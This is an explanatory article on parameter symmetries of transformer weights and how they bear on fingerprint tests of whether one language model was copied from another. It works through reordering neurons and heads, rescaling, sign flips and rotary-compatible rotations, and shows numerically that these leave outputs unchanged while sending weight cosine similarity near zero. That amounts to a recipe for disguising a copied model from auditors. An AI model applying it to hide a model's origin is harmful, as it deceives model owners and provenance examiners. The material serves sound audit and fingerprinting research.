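# Weight-space symmetries and invariant functions for comparing transformer parameters

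## What is stored in a transformer's weights, and what is an invariant of them?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all of that computation is multiplying vectors by large matrices of stored numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. A developer who releases an open-weight model publishes the trained weights as a file, which anyone can download, train further and republish under another name.

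In practice, an examiner may have the weights of a known source model and a suspect model, and need to decide whether the suspect's developer started from the source's weights or from new random ones. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) treats this as a yes-or-no classification problem, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor in a similar position. One real case involved Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model that leaked from the company Mistral. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared its weights with those of Meta's Llama 2 70B and concluded that Miqu derives from Llama 2. The p-value (the probability of a match at least this close between unrelated models) was too small to store as a 64-bit number.

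Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent whenever their random starting weights were drawn separately, even if they trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs (distillation). So a test of ancestry cannot detect that a developer copied a model's behaviour without using its weights. The test can also come out positive for two models fine-tuned from the same third model, and a single similarity score does not show which of two related models came first.

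### The examiner's position and the suspect's options

The examiner has the complete weight files for both models and knows the number, width and order of their layers, but has no access to the suspect model's training data, logs or earlier checkpoints. With the complete files, the examiner can also run both models on text and compare their internal activations, as some of the tests by Zhu and colleagues do. Other measures use only the stored weights.

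The suspect's developer may have taken the source's weights, trained them further, and then disguised the result:

```
θ_suspect = T(θ_source + δ)
```

The drift δ comes from further training and generally changes the model's outputs; it is zero for a plain copy. T changes the stored numbers without changing the outputs. Reordering and rescaling can both do this, and *FNF* (2026) notes that they get a copied model past simple fingerprints (short summaries used to recognise a model) that compare weights directly.

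"Without retraining" limits T. The developer may do any matrix arithmetic on the file, such as reordering rows and columns or multiplying by an invertible matrix or by constants, but may not take gradient steps, the small data-driven adjustments that make up training. Such arithmetic needs no training data and little computing.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a disguise that takes more compute. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of a Llama 2 descendant one at a time with randomly initialised ones, and trained each replacement for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old block's outputs. This is retraining, so it falls outside the limit. Rebuilding a model at another size is also a separate problem. For example, the makers of SOLAR-10.7B expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48, which *FNF* classes as "weight repackaging".

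### One token's path through the model

Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in July 2023, is a convenient example because its sizes are public and it has the same architecture as the first 7B Llama and the 21 models on which Zhu and colleagues ran their main tests. Newer models keep most of its parts, including its position encoding, which *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls a core component of modern transformers. The main difference here is grouped-query attention, which Llama-2-7B lacks and which *HydraHead* (2026) describes as the predominant form of attention in modern models.

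Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, lists the sizes: 32 layers, a residual stream of width d = 4,096, 32 attention heads, a feed-forward width of m = 11,008 and a vocabulary of V = 32,000 tokens. Vectors are rows and multiply matrices from the left, so a matrix that takes a vector of width a to one of width b has shape a × b. (Some papers use columns instead, and their matrices are the transposes of these.)

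The path begins in the embedding matrix E, which has one row per vocabulary token. The token's number picks out a row, and those 4,096 numbers are the first value of the token's residual stream, the vector that it carries through the whole network. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP, for multilayer perceptron), and each block reads the stream and adds something to it:

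```
x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))
x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))
```

This arrangement is called "pre-norm" because the normalisation comes before each block. The block works on a normalised copy of the stream, and nothing rescales the stream itself. *LLaMA* (2023) adopted pre-norm to make training more stable, and Llama 2 kept it.

The normalisation is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019):

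```
Norm(x) = (x / RMS(x)) ⊙ g
RMS(x)  = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)
```

Here ⊙ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and g is the norm gain, a vector of d learned numbers that are all initialized to one. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates; Zhang and Sennrich dropped that step and got comparable results in less time. Dividing by the RMS rescales every vector to length √d, which is 64 in Llama-2-7B. The divisor depends only on the length of x, so rotating x does not change it. The gain's effect does depend on the choice of coordinates, because each entry of g scales a single coordinate.

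The gain g can be folded into the matrices applied to the normalised vector. Multiplying row i of each of these matrices by gᵢ and setting g to all ones leaves the block's output unchanged. Cancedda folds the gain of every norm in this way before analysing the matrices.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It has H = 32 heads, each of width d_h = d/H = 128. Each head has its own slices of W_Q, W_K and W_V, each 4,096 × 128, which turn every token's normalised vector n into a query, a key and a value. A token's score with itself or an earlier token is the inner product of its query with that token's key, divided by √d_h. A softmax turns each token's scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the head averages the values, weighted by these shares. The head's slice of W_O, 128 × 4,096, maps the average back to the width of the stream, and the block sums the results of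 all 32 heads.

Nothing in this account so far depends on where an earlier token stands. Rotary position encoding cuts each query and key into pairs of coordinates (64 pairs in Llama-2-7B) and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The turns preserve the vectors' lengths, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out, and in the score between positions s and t only the difference survives:

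```
score(s, t) = n_s W_Q R_(s−t) W_Kᵀ n_tᵀ / √d_h
```

The rotation R sits between W_Q and W_K, so a change to these two matrices cancels only if it commutes with R. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that this makes the set of permitted changes much smaller.

Grouped-query attention reduces memory traffic when a model generates text. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which divides the query heads into groups that each share one key head and one value head. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, whereas Llama 2 7B has 32 of each. Sharing also restricts which weight changes preserve the model's function, because every query head in a group must offset any change to the shared key head.

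After attention comes the gated MLP, which He and colleagues write in the same row-vector form:

```
MLP(n) = (σ(n W_G) ⊙ (n W_U)) W_D
```

In Llama 2, σ is Swish, a smooth function that multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. Each of the 11,008 hidden coordinates is a neuron. The weights of neuron j are column j of the gate projection W_G, column j of the up projection W_U and row j of the down projection W_D. The neuron takes the inner product of n with each of its two columns, applies σ to the one from W_G, and multiplies the two results. This product scales the neuron's row of W_D, and the block's output is the sum of the scaled rows over all neurons.

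When the token has passed through all 32 layers, a last RMSNorm and the output matrix W_out turn its residual stream into 32,000 scores, one per vocabulary token, and a softmax makes these into probabilities. With H_kv for the number of key-value heads, the whole file looks like this:

| Symbol | What it does | Shape | In Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | embedding | V × d | 32,000 × 4,096 |
| g | norm gain (two per layer, one at the end) | d | 4,096 |
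| W_Q | queries, all heads side by side | d × H·d_h | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| W_K, W_V | keys and values | d × H_kv·d_h | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| W_O | attention output | H·d_h × d | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| W_G, W_U | gate and up projections | d × m | 4,096 × 11,008 |
| W_D | down projection | m × d | 11,008 × 4,096 |
| W_out | output scores | d × V | 4,096 × 32,000 |

These sizes give a total of 6,738,415,616 numbers. The MLP matrices contain 64 per cent of them and the attention matrices 32 per cent, while the 65 norm gains contain 266,240 in total.

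Every matrix in the table has one side of width d, which connects to the residual stream. E, W_O and W_D write to the stream, and the others read from it. The other side corresponds to the heads or neurons of a single block, or to the vocabulary. Weight changes that preserve the output can act on the side specific to one block or on the stream that all blocks share, and the constraints differ between these two cases.

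### Symmetries, orbits and invariants

Let θ stand for all the numbers in the file and f(θ, x) for the model's output on input x. A symmetry of the weights is a reversible change T such that

```
f(T(θ), x) = f(θ, x)   for every θ and every x
```

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call this a functional symmetry. It is the strictest notion in their survey; looser ones preserve only the training loss, or only the outputs on a particular batch of data. For an example, exchange neurons 5 and 9 of one MLP block by swapping columns 5 and 9 in both W_G and W_U, and rows 5 and 9 in W_D. The block still adds up the same 11,008 contributions. (The equality is mathematical. On a real machine, adding numbers in another order can alter the last digits.)

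Applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, doing nothing is a symmetry, and each symmetry has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call a collection of changes with these properties a group. The reorderings of one block's neurons form a group with 11,008! members (11,008 factorial, the number of ways to order 11,008 neurons).

The orbit of a weight file is the set of all files that the symmetries in a group can turn it into. If no two neurons in a block are identical, reordering the neurons in that one block gives an orbit of 11,008! files, a number with nearly 40,000 digits, and all of them compute the same function. Other orbits are continuous. For example, multiplying column j of W_U by any nonzero number c and row j of W_D by 1/c leaves the output unchanged.

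An invariant of a symmetry T is a quantity I(θ), computed from the weights θ, for which I(T(θ)) = I(θ). The sum of the squared entries of W_U is an invariant of neuron reordering, because reordering the columns doesn't change the sum, but it is not an invariant of the rescaling by c, which changes the size of a column. So a claim that a fingerprint is invariant is incomplete unless it specifies the symmetries.

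A full list of symmetries would let us check a fingerprint against each one. Such lists exist for some components. Tran and colleagues give one for multi-head attention, with and without rotary position embeddings, that is complete except on a negligible set of weight settings. For whole networks, however, Zhu and colleagues write that they cannot enumerate every output-preserving change for any nontrivial deep model.

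Two files can also compute the same function without lying in the same orbit of the familiar symmetries. Zhao and colleagues give an example using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When a = 0, the neuron ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1, yet no reordering or rescaling takes one setting to the other.

### What makes an invariant useful

An invariant can help the examiner only if the transformation T leaves it unchanged. That condition is easy to meet on its own. For example, reordering and rescaling the weights never changes the number of layers. But this number cannot distinguish Llama-2-7B from the other models that Zhu and colleagues tested, which come from six separate training runs on the same architecture and also have 32 layers.

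Second, the quantity should change little during fine-tuning but differ clearly between independent models. Fine-tuning can be extensive. According to Zhu and colleagues, Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent of the number used in the original training.

Comparing models' outputs meets the first demand perfectly, because a symmetry by definition leaves the output unchanged, but it failed the second in tests by Zhu and colleagues. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, to compare the next-token predictions of Llama-2-7B with those of other models. CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, was further away (a log divergence of −10.62) than two independent models, the first LLaMA (−11.10) and Amber (−10.69). One plausible reason is that models trained separately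 on similar text arrive at similar predictions, while training a descendant on program code changes its predictions.

He and colleagues quantify the second demand as the lowest similarity score among related pairs minus the highest among unrelated pairs. If this gap is positive, every pair in the test set can be classified correctly with a single threshold, but that threshold may not work for pairs outside the set.

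The two demands partly conflict, because a function that ignores a change also discards whatever distinguished the files before and after it. For example, the sum of squares reduces the 45 million entries of one W_U to a single number. Reordering does not change that number, but an independent model trained by a similar recipe could well have almost the same one.

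## Why does comparing the raw numbers fail?

The simplest comparison checks whether two files contain the same numbers, and it fails as soon as someone trains a copy further. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version, and none of the 291 stored arrays matched byte for byte. But the numbers had changed only slightly, so measuring how close they are may still work.

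The usual choice is cosine similarity. The examiner lines up the two models' matrices layer by layer, writes each model's entries out as one long vector, and computes

```
cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)
```

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *HuRef* that once a model has converged in its original training, further training barely changes the direction of this vector. They compared LLaMA-7B with ten models derived from it, including Alpaca (instruction tuning), Chinese-LLaMA (long continued training in a new language) and MiniGPT-4 (added image input), and found cosines between 0.9952 and 0.9991. Four independent models of the same size (Baichuan, OpenLLaMA, InternLM and Llama 2) had cosines between 0.0028 and 0.0151.

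The geometry behind these numbers is simple. If the drift δ is perpendicular to the source's vector θ, the cosine between θ and θ + δ is 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the length of δ divided by the length of θ. A cosine of 0.9991 then corresponds to a drift of about 4 per cent of the source's length, and 0.9952 to about 10 per cent. Two random vectors with 6.7 billion entries, on the other hand, have a typical cosine of around 0.00001. The independent models scored a few hundred to a thousand times higher than that, so they probably share a little structure. (The norm gains may contribute if Zeng and colleagues included them, since they start at one in every model.)

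The random starting weights appear to matter more than the training recipe. Zeng and colleagues trained four 350-million-parameter models with the same architecture, data batches and settings, varying only the random seed. The models were almost unrelated, with similarities of 0.021 to 0.024, although the test compared products of the weights rather than the raw vector.

Raw cosine needs no training data and no test prompts, and researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *AttnDiff* (2026).

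### Penalising similarity during training

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether someone could turn the vector away from LLaMA's on purpose and keep a working model. They repeated Alpaca's fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B with an added penalty:

```
loss = Alpaca's ordinary loss + |cos(θ, θ_LLaMA)|
```

They then scored the resulting models on eight standard benchmarks. Ordinary Alpaca averaged 62.5. With the penalty, the average fell to 40.3 at a cosine of 0.9713, which is an angle of 14 degrees from LLaMA. Three models with lower similarities averaged about 33, which is close to guessing. These three got about 50 per cent right on PIQA, which offers two answers per question.

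So lowering the similarity this way damages the model. *HuRef* concludes more broadly that a model can hardly keep the base model's performance without keeping a high cosine similarity to it. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because it tested only one way of moving the weights.

The method was also crude, because the penalty depends only on the two weight vectors and not on what the model computes. Its gradient is zero at the start, when the two vectors are equal, and afterwards it pushes the weights further in whatever direction fine-tuning has already moved them. Only Alpaca's ordinary loss counteracts the damage. Reordering neurons moves the weights to a distant point that gives the same function, and there is no particular reason for small steps on this loss to end up there.

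Ordinary training can lower the cosine much further and still give a usable model. Wang compared Qwen2.5 base models with four code and mathematics models that developers had made by continuing pretraining from the base weights, and found average cosines between 0.53 and 0.75. Lowering the cosine this way takes a great deal of training, but a suspect can get a low score without any training.

### Breaking the measure by hand

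Consider an MLP with one input number x, two neurons, one output and no gate:

```
f(x) = 1·σ(3x) + 2·σ(−x)
```

The incoming weights are 3 and −1 and the outgoing weights are 1 and 2, so the file is the vector (3, −1, 1, 2). Now exchange the two neurons, each with both of its weights. The file becomes (−1, 3, 2, 1), and the function is

```
f(x) = 2·σ(−x) + 1·σ(3x)
```

This is the same sum in another order, so the output is the same for every x. Both vectors have length √15, and their cosine is

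```
(3·(−1) + (−1)·3 + 1·2 + 2·1) / 15 = −2/15 ≈ −0.13
```

By this measure, an exact copy is less similar to its source than Llama 2 is to LLaMA. The conference slides for *HuRef* show the same trick with four neurons.

One MLP block in Llama-2-7B has 11,008! (about 10^39,700) possible neuron orderings, and reordering all 32 blocks separately gives about 10^1,270,000 combinations. This count alone does not show that the measure fails, because some reorderings, such as swapping just two neurons, hardly affect the cosine. We need the cosine after a typical reordering, and we can calculate its average.

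Write w_j for the vector of all of neuron j's weights. A reordering π puts neuron π(j) where neuron j used to be, so the cosine between the old block and the new one is

```
cos = Σ_j w_j · w_π(j)  /  Σ_j ‖w_j‖²
```

Over all possible orderings, each neuron gets compared equally often with every neuron in the block, including itself. The average is therefore

```
average cos = ‖w̄‖²  /  mean of ‖w_j‖²
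```

where w̄ is the average of the vectors w_j. The cosine that survives is the part of the neurons' weights that all of them have in common. If the neurons point in unrelated directions, this is about 1/m for m neurons, or 0.00009 for Llama-2-7B. That is roughly what we'd get if a random ordering left a single neuron in its old place, which is also the average number that it does leave.

### The same test on real models

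Wang ran this test on block 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose MLP has 8,960 neurons. The reordering lowered the cosine similarity between the base model's MLP and the instruction-tuned version's from about 1.000 to about 0.002. The block's output changed by at most 0.0000095, which is rounding error.

Attention heads can also trade places, provided that each head's slices of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O move together and the grouping in grouped-query attention stays intact. Wang applied a random head permutation to one block in each of three instruction-tuned models and compared it with the matching base block. A second test rescaled the norm gain and compensated in the matrices that follow it. The results are averages over the arrays in the attention block:

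| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, no change | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9994 |
| Cosine, heads reordered | 0.1344 | 0.0727 | 0.1522 |
| Cosine, gain rescaled | 0.9666 | 0.9677 | 0.9431 |
| Relative distance, no change | 0.0037 | 0.0050 | 0.0207 |
| Relative distance, heads reordered | 0.6527 | 0.6808 | 0.6502 |
| Relative distance, gain rescaled | 0.0856 | 0.0847 | 0.1529 |

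Reordering the heads gave cosines of 0.07 to 0.15, well above the 0.002 for MLP neurons, plausibly because a block has at most a few dozen heads, so one that happens to stay in place accounts for several per cent of the total. Each cosine comes from a single random reordering of one block per model, so the differences between the three models probably mean little, but the fall from 0.999 or more is far too large to be due to chance.

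*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even lower raw cosine, 0.0000, after permuting Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. But in the same test, a comparison of the models' outputs also fell to 0.0000, and a true symmetry does not change the outputs. The permutation may therefore have changed what the models compute, or at least the order of the outputs. Wang's MLP test is better evidence because it measured the change in output directly.

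A cosine of 0.99 across billions of numbers is very strong evidence of shared weights, since independent training does not produce it by chance. Independent training produces a cosine near zero, but a copy with its neurons, heads and stream coordinates reordered can score nearly as low, so a low cosine does not establish that two models were trained independently. Values in between are also easy to misread. Wang's abstract cites the cosine of about 0.64 between Qwen2.5-Coder and the general Qwen2.5 base as a case of independent training, while the body of the paper correctly states that Coder started from the base model's weights.

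### Distance and other entry-by-entry measures

Changing the formula does not help as long as it still compares each stored number with the number at the same position in the other file. Take Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between the two vectors:

```
‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 ‖a‖ ‖b‖ cos(a, b)
```

Reordering does not change the length of either vector, so the distance after a reordering depends only on the cosine. If the cosine falls to zero, the distance rises to that of an unrelated model whose vector has the same length. In the two-neuron example, the distance between the original and its copy is √34, slightly more than the √30 between two perpendicular vectors of that length.

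The distances in the table follow the same pattern. They fit a formula that divides the distance between two matrices by the sum of their lengths, which gives 0.71 when the matrices are perpendicular and equal in length. After the head permutation, the three models score between 0.65 and 0.68.

The argument extends to any measure that adds up differences position by position:

```
D(θ, θ′) = Σ_i d(θ_i, θ′_i),   with d(a, a) = 0 and d(a, b) > 0 when a ≠ b
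```

The total absolute difference and the number of differing entries both have this form. A symmetry T gives a copy T(θ) that computes the same function as θ, but D(θ, T(θ)) is nonzero whenever T changes any stored number. After a thorough reordering of the neurons, D compares each weight with one from an essentially unrelated neuron, much as it would for an independent model.

Different symmetries affect these measures to different degrees. Multiplying the whole vector by a single constant doesn't change the cosine, because the cosine divides by the vectors' lengths. Wang's rescaling test multiplied each entry of the norm gain by a random constant between 0.5 and 2 and divided the matching rows of W_Q, W_K and W_V by the same constant. The cosine fell only to between 0.94 and 0.97, while the relative distance grew by a factor of 7 to 23.

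The cosine falls only mildly because of the constants chosen. If the rows of a matrix have similar lengths, dividing them by constants drawn uniformly from that range gives a cosine of 0.924 with the original. The test leaves W_O unchanged, so the average over the four attention matrices is 0.943, as Wang measured for Llama-3.1-8B. But the constants can also be negative. If the developer flips the signs of a random half of the gain's entries and of the matching rows, the outputs stay the same but the cosines of W_Q, W_K and W_V fall to about zero.

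Sometimes the weights of related models stop matching position by position even though nobody tried to disguise the relationship. Zhang and colleagues computed raw cosine similarities between Llama-2-7B and six models derived from it. Two lightly fine-tuned models scored 0.998. WizardMath, trained on another 1.8 billion tokens, scored 0.025, and three models with still more training scored about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the amount of fine-tuning.

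That explanation is hard to accept for WizardMath. It scored 0.9994 on *HuRef*'s products of weights, which come from the last two layers, so those layers can hardly have changed much. Chinese-LLaMA, which also went through long further training, kept a raw cosine of 0.9968 with the first LLaMA in Zeng and colleagues' test.

A shift in the weights' positions could explain the difference. If a developer adds one token to the vocabulary, E gains a row of 4,096 numbers, and every weight stored after that row moves 4,096 places along the flattened vector. Unless the examiner trims the extra row, the comparison pairs almost every weight with the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues note that one of their low scorers, Chinese-Llama-2, has an enlarged vocabulary. They do not say whether they corrected for this or whether the other three low scorers also have enlarged vocabularies.

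## Which changes inside an attention or MLP block leave the output unchanged?

A block affects the rest of a transformer only through the vector it adds to the residual stream. If a developer rewrites one block's matrices so that this vector stays the same for every input, nothing else in the file has to change, and the developer can do the same in every other block. Zhao and colleagues give the general rule that a network inherits the symmetries of all its parts. (Rotating the residual stream itself is different, because every block then has to change at once.)

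### Neurons: reordering and rescaling

The simplest change inside a block reorders its neurons. With a permutation matrix P of size m × m, it reads

```
W_G → W_G P      W_U → W_U P      W_D → Pᵀ W_D
```

Multiplying W_G and W_U on the right by a permutation matrix P changes the hidden vector h = σ(n W_G) ⊙ (n W_U) to hP, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. If W_D is also replaced by PᵀW_D, the down projection gives hP·PᵀW_D = hW_D, so the output is unchanged.

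*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proves this for gated MLPs in general, provided that P is applied to both the gate and up projections. It also notes that P cannot be an arbitrary rotation, because σ would then act on mixtures of neurons. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes the same obstacle. We can insert RRᵀ between h and W_D for any rotation R and merge Rᵀ into W_D, but R would have to merge into a matrix before σ, and in general it can't.

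Rescaling a neuron depends on what σ does to a multiple of its input. The older kind of MLP has two matrices and no gate, often with ReLU as its σ, and ReLU satisfies

```
ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z)      for every c > 0
```

If c is positive, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so we can multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the output. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this the neuron-wise rescaling symmetry. The identity fails for negative c; with c = −1 and z = 3, the left side is 0 and the right side is −3. A tanh neuron allows a change of sign, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but no other rescaling.

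In a gated MLP the freedom lies between the up and down projections. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal,

```
W_U → W_U D      W_D → D⁻¹ W_D
```

leaves the output unchanged. The up projection enters the hidden vector linearly, so h becomes hD, and hD·D⁻¹W_D = hW_D. Each neuron has its own constant c, and because σ never acts on the up projection, c can be negative. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the symmetry in this form, for any invertible diagonal matrix.

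The gate weights have no such freedom, because doubling the input of Swish (also called SiLU) does not multiply its output by a fixed number:

| Gate input z | Swish(z) | Swish(2z) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.762 | 2.41 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.238 | 0.89 |

Doubling a neuron's gate weights would multiply its contribution by 2.41 for one token and by 0.89 for another, so no constant in W_U or W_D can undo both changes. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that a gated MLP has as many free scales as a ReLU MLP of the same width, one per neuron, but on a different pair of matrices. The block-level changes that preserve the output can therefore reorder the columns of W_G but cannot alter their entries.

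Reordering and rescaling combine into one formula, which *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives in column form. In row form it is

```
W_G → W_G P      W_U → W_U P D      W_D → D⁻¹ Pᵀ W_D
```

That paper is about compression, and searches the equivalent files for one that takes up less space. Its toy example uses powers of two as scales, which are also useful for disguising a model because they avoid rounding errors. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the result is exact unless it is too large or too small to store. Flipping a number's sign also causes no rounding error.

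The rescaled model gives the same outputs but trains differently. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that rescaling changes the gradients of a neuron's up and down weights in opposite directions. If c = 10, the up weights become ten times larger and their gradient becomes ten times smaller. So it can matter whether a developer rescales before or after further training.

### Heads: reordering and invertible matrices

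Whole heads can trade places, as in Wang's test, for the same reason that neurons can: the block adds up their contributions. Each head also has a much larger freedom of its own. Let C and B be any two invertible matrices of size d_h × d_h, and write C⁻ᵀ for the transpose of the inverse of C. Without rotary positions, the following changes to one head's slices preserve its output:

```
W_Q → W_Q C      W_K → W_K C⁻ᵀ
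W_V → W_V B      W_O → B⁻¹ W_O
```

For the first line, the scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and

```
(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ
```

For the second line, let N be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' normalised vectors, and let S be the matrix of attention shares. The head's contribution is S N W_V W_O, and inserting B B⁻¹ between W_V and W_O does not change it.

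A head's query and key weights can change without changing the inner products between queries and keys. For example, in a head of width 2, suppose one token's query is (2, 1) and another token's key is (3, 4), so their inner product is 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. Let C be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). With the query and key written as row vectors, multiplying the query by C gives (2, 3), and multiplying the key by the inverse transpose of C gives (−1, 4). Their inner product is still 2·(−1) + 3·4 = 10.

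Attention allows any invertible matrix here because no coordinate-by-coordinate function is applied between the paired matrices. The MLP applies its activation function there, so it allows only permutations and scales. The softmax in attention is also nonlinear, but it acts on the scores between tokens, not on the coordinates inside a head. Rotations, reorderings of a head's coordinates and rescalings are special cases of C and B.

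### Is the list for attention complete?

For plain multi-head attention it is, apart from exceptional weight settings. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, considered two sets of attention weights with the same number of heads that give the same output for every input sequence of every length. They proved that the second set must come from the first by reordering the heads and choosing a matrix C and a matrix B for each head. The theorem needs these assumptions:

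- The widths of the heads are at most d.
- Every product W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O has the highest rank that its factors allow, which is d_h.
- Within each set, no two heads have the same product W_Q W_Kᵀ.

The main step of the proof is to show that heads are independent, meaning that if several heads with different products W_Q W_Kᵀ sum to zero for every input, then each of their products W_V W_O is zero. The difference between the first and second attention functions is zero for every input, although none of the products W_V W_O is zero. Each head in the first set must therefore have the same W_Q W_Kᵀ as a head in the second, and the two cancel only if their products W_V W_O are also equal. Finally, two factorizations of the same rank-d_h matrix into factors of width d_h can differ only by an invertible matrix between the factors.

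When the assumptions fail, more changes leave the output unchanged. If one column of a head's W_K is all zeros, the rank is too low, and the matching column of W_Q can hold any numbers without affecting the output. If two heads have the same W_Q W_Kᵀ, they have the same attention weights, so together they act like a single head with values of width 2·d_h, and an invertible matrix of that size can mix their values.

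Tran and colleagues argued in 2024 that the assumptions hold in practice because random starting weights satisfy them with probability one. The assumptions can fail in a pruned model. If pruning sets a head's slice of W_O to zero, the head contributes nothing, so its query, key and value weights can take any values without changing the output.

The theorem covers only the attention function, without biases, rotary position embeddings, grouped queries, or normalised queries and keys. For a whole transformer block, the same paper claims only that the changes it lists preserve the output. The list is incomplete because it includes reordering the ReLU MLP's neurons but omits rescaling them by positive constants.

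### Rotary positions

Rotary encoding puts a rotation R_τ between the query and key matrices, where τ is the distance between the two tokens. Suppose we replace W_Q by W_Q C and W_K by W_K C′. The scores stay the same if

```
C R_τ C′ᵀ = R_τ      for every distance τ
```

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) solves this condition by first setting τ = 0. The rotation is then the identity, so C′ must be C⁻ᵀ, as before. Substituting C′ = C⁻ᵀ into the condition at the other distances gives C R_τ = R_τ C, so C must commute with every position rotation.

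(The first step takes some care in a real model. At distance zero the query and the key come from the same token, so the score reveals only the symmetric part of W_Q W_Kᵀ. Tran and colleagues allow for this in their 2026 proof.)

If R_τ turns every pair of coordinates at a different speed, a matrix that commutes with it cannot mix one pair with another, and within each pair it must have the form

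```
[ a  −b ]
[ b   a ]      with a and b not both zero
```

This matrix rotates each pair of coordinates and scales it by √(a² + b²). If each pair is treated as a complex number, the position rotation multiplies it by a complex number of length one, and the matrix multiplies it by a + bi or a − bi, depending on the convention. The two operations therefore commute, because the order of multiplication does not matter. On the key side, C⁻ᵀ rotates the pair by the same angle but divides by the scale.

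In the small example with query (2, 1) and key (3, 4), let the position rotation be the quarter turn with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The original score is then −5. Taking C to be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) changes the score to −11, so this C is no longer a symmetry. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) is permitted. It rotates a coordinate pair by 45 degrees and lengthens it by a factor of √2. With this choice, the query becomes (1, 3) and the key becomes (−0.5, 3.5), and the score remains 10 without the quarter turn and −5 with it.

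The standard rotary speeds all differ, since they fall by a constant factor from one pair to the next. If m pairs shared a speed, any invertible m × m complex matrix could mix them. In a model that rotates only part of each head, any invertible matrix can still mix the unrotated coordinates.

In their 2026 paper, Tran and colleagues extend the maximality theorem to this case by proving that rotary attention has only these symmetries: head reorderings, one rotation and one scale per coordinate pair between W_Q and W_K, and any invertible matrix between W_V and W_O. The assumptions resemble those of 2024: each of a head's four matrices has rank d_h, and the heads differ in the family of products W_Q R_τ W_Kᵀ that they form over all distances. Older models with sinusoidal positions lose no symmetries, because they add a position vector to the input before the attention block, which leaves the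 attention function unchanged.

*GaugeQuant* uses rotations to make a model easier to store in fewer bits. It ignores the query-key rotations that rotary positions allow, on the grounds that they have too few parameters to help. Disguising a copied model takes far fewer parameters than that. In Llama-2-7B, each layer's query matrix has 2,048 coordinate pairs. If a developer rotates each pair by its own random angle, the cosine similarity between the old and new W_Q is zero on average, with a typical magnitude of about 0.016 when the pairs are of similar size.

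In *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed that a provider use such changes to mark each customer's copy of a model differently, so that the provider can tell who leaked it. They reordered the heads and neurons of LLaMA-7B in 3.5 seconds and rotated its queries and keys in 7.4 seconds. After fine-tuning a marked model, they could still recover every byte of the mark, so ordinary fine-tuning does not undo the changes. They acknowledge that a customer who knows the method can apply further changes of the same kind without affecting the model's output.

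### Grouped queries

With grouped queries, all the query heads that share a key head have to use the same C:

```
W_Q,i → W_Q,i C      for every query head i in the group
W_K   → W_K C⁻ᵀ
```

Similarly, multiplying the group's W_V by an invertible matrix B leaves the output unchanged if we also multiply every W_O slice in the group by B⁻¹.

Reordering is also more limited. Individual query heads can be swapped only within their group, along with their slices of W_Q and W_O, though whole groups can also be swapped. For the 64 query heads and 8 groups of Llama 2 70B, this reduces the number of possible orderings in one layer from 64!, about 10⁸⁹, to about 10⁴¹.

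Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove a completeness theorem for grouped-query attention without rotary positions, showing that one C and one B per group account for every equivalent weight setting close to a given one. The theorem again assumes full rank and distinct products W_Q W_Kᵀ. The result is local, so it does not cover reorderings, which move the weights to a distant point.

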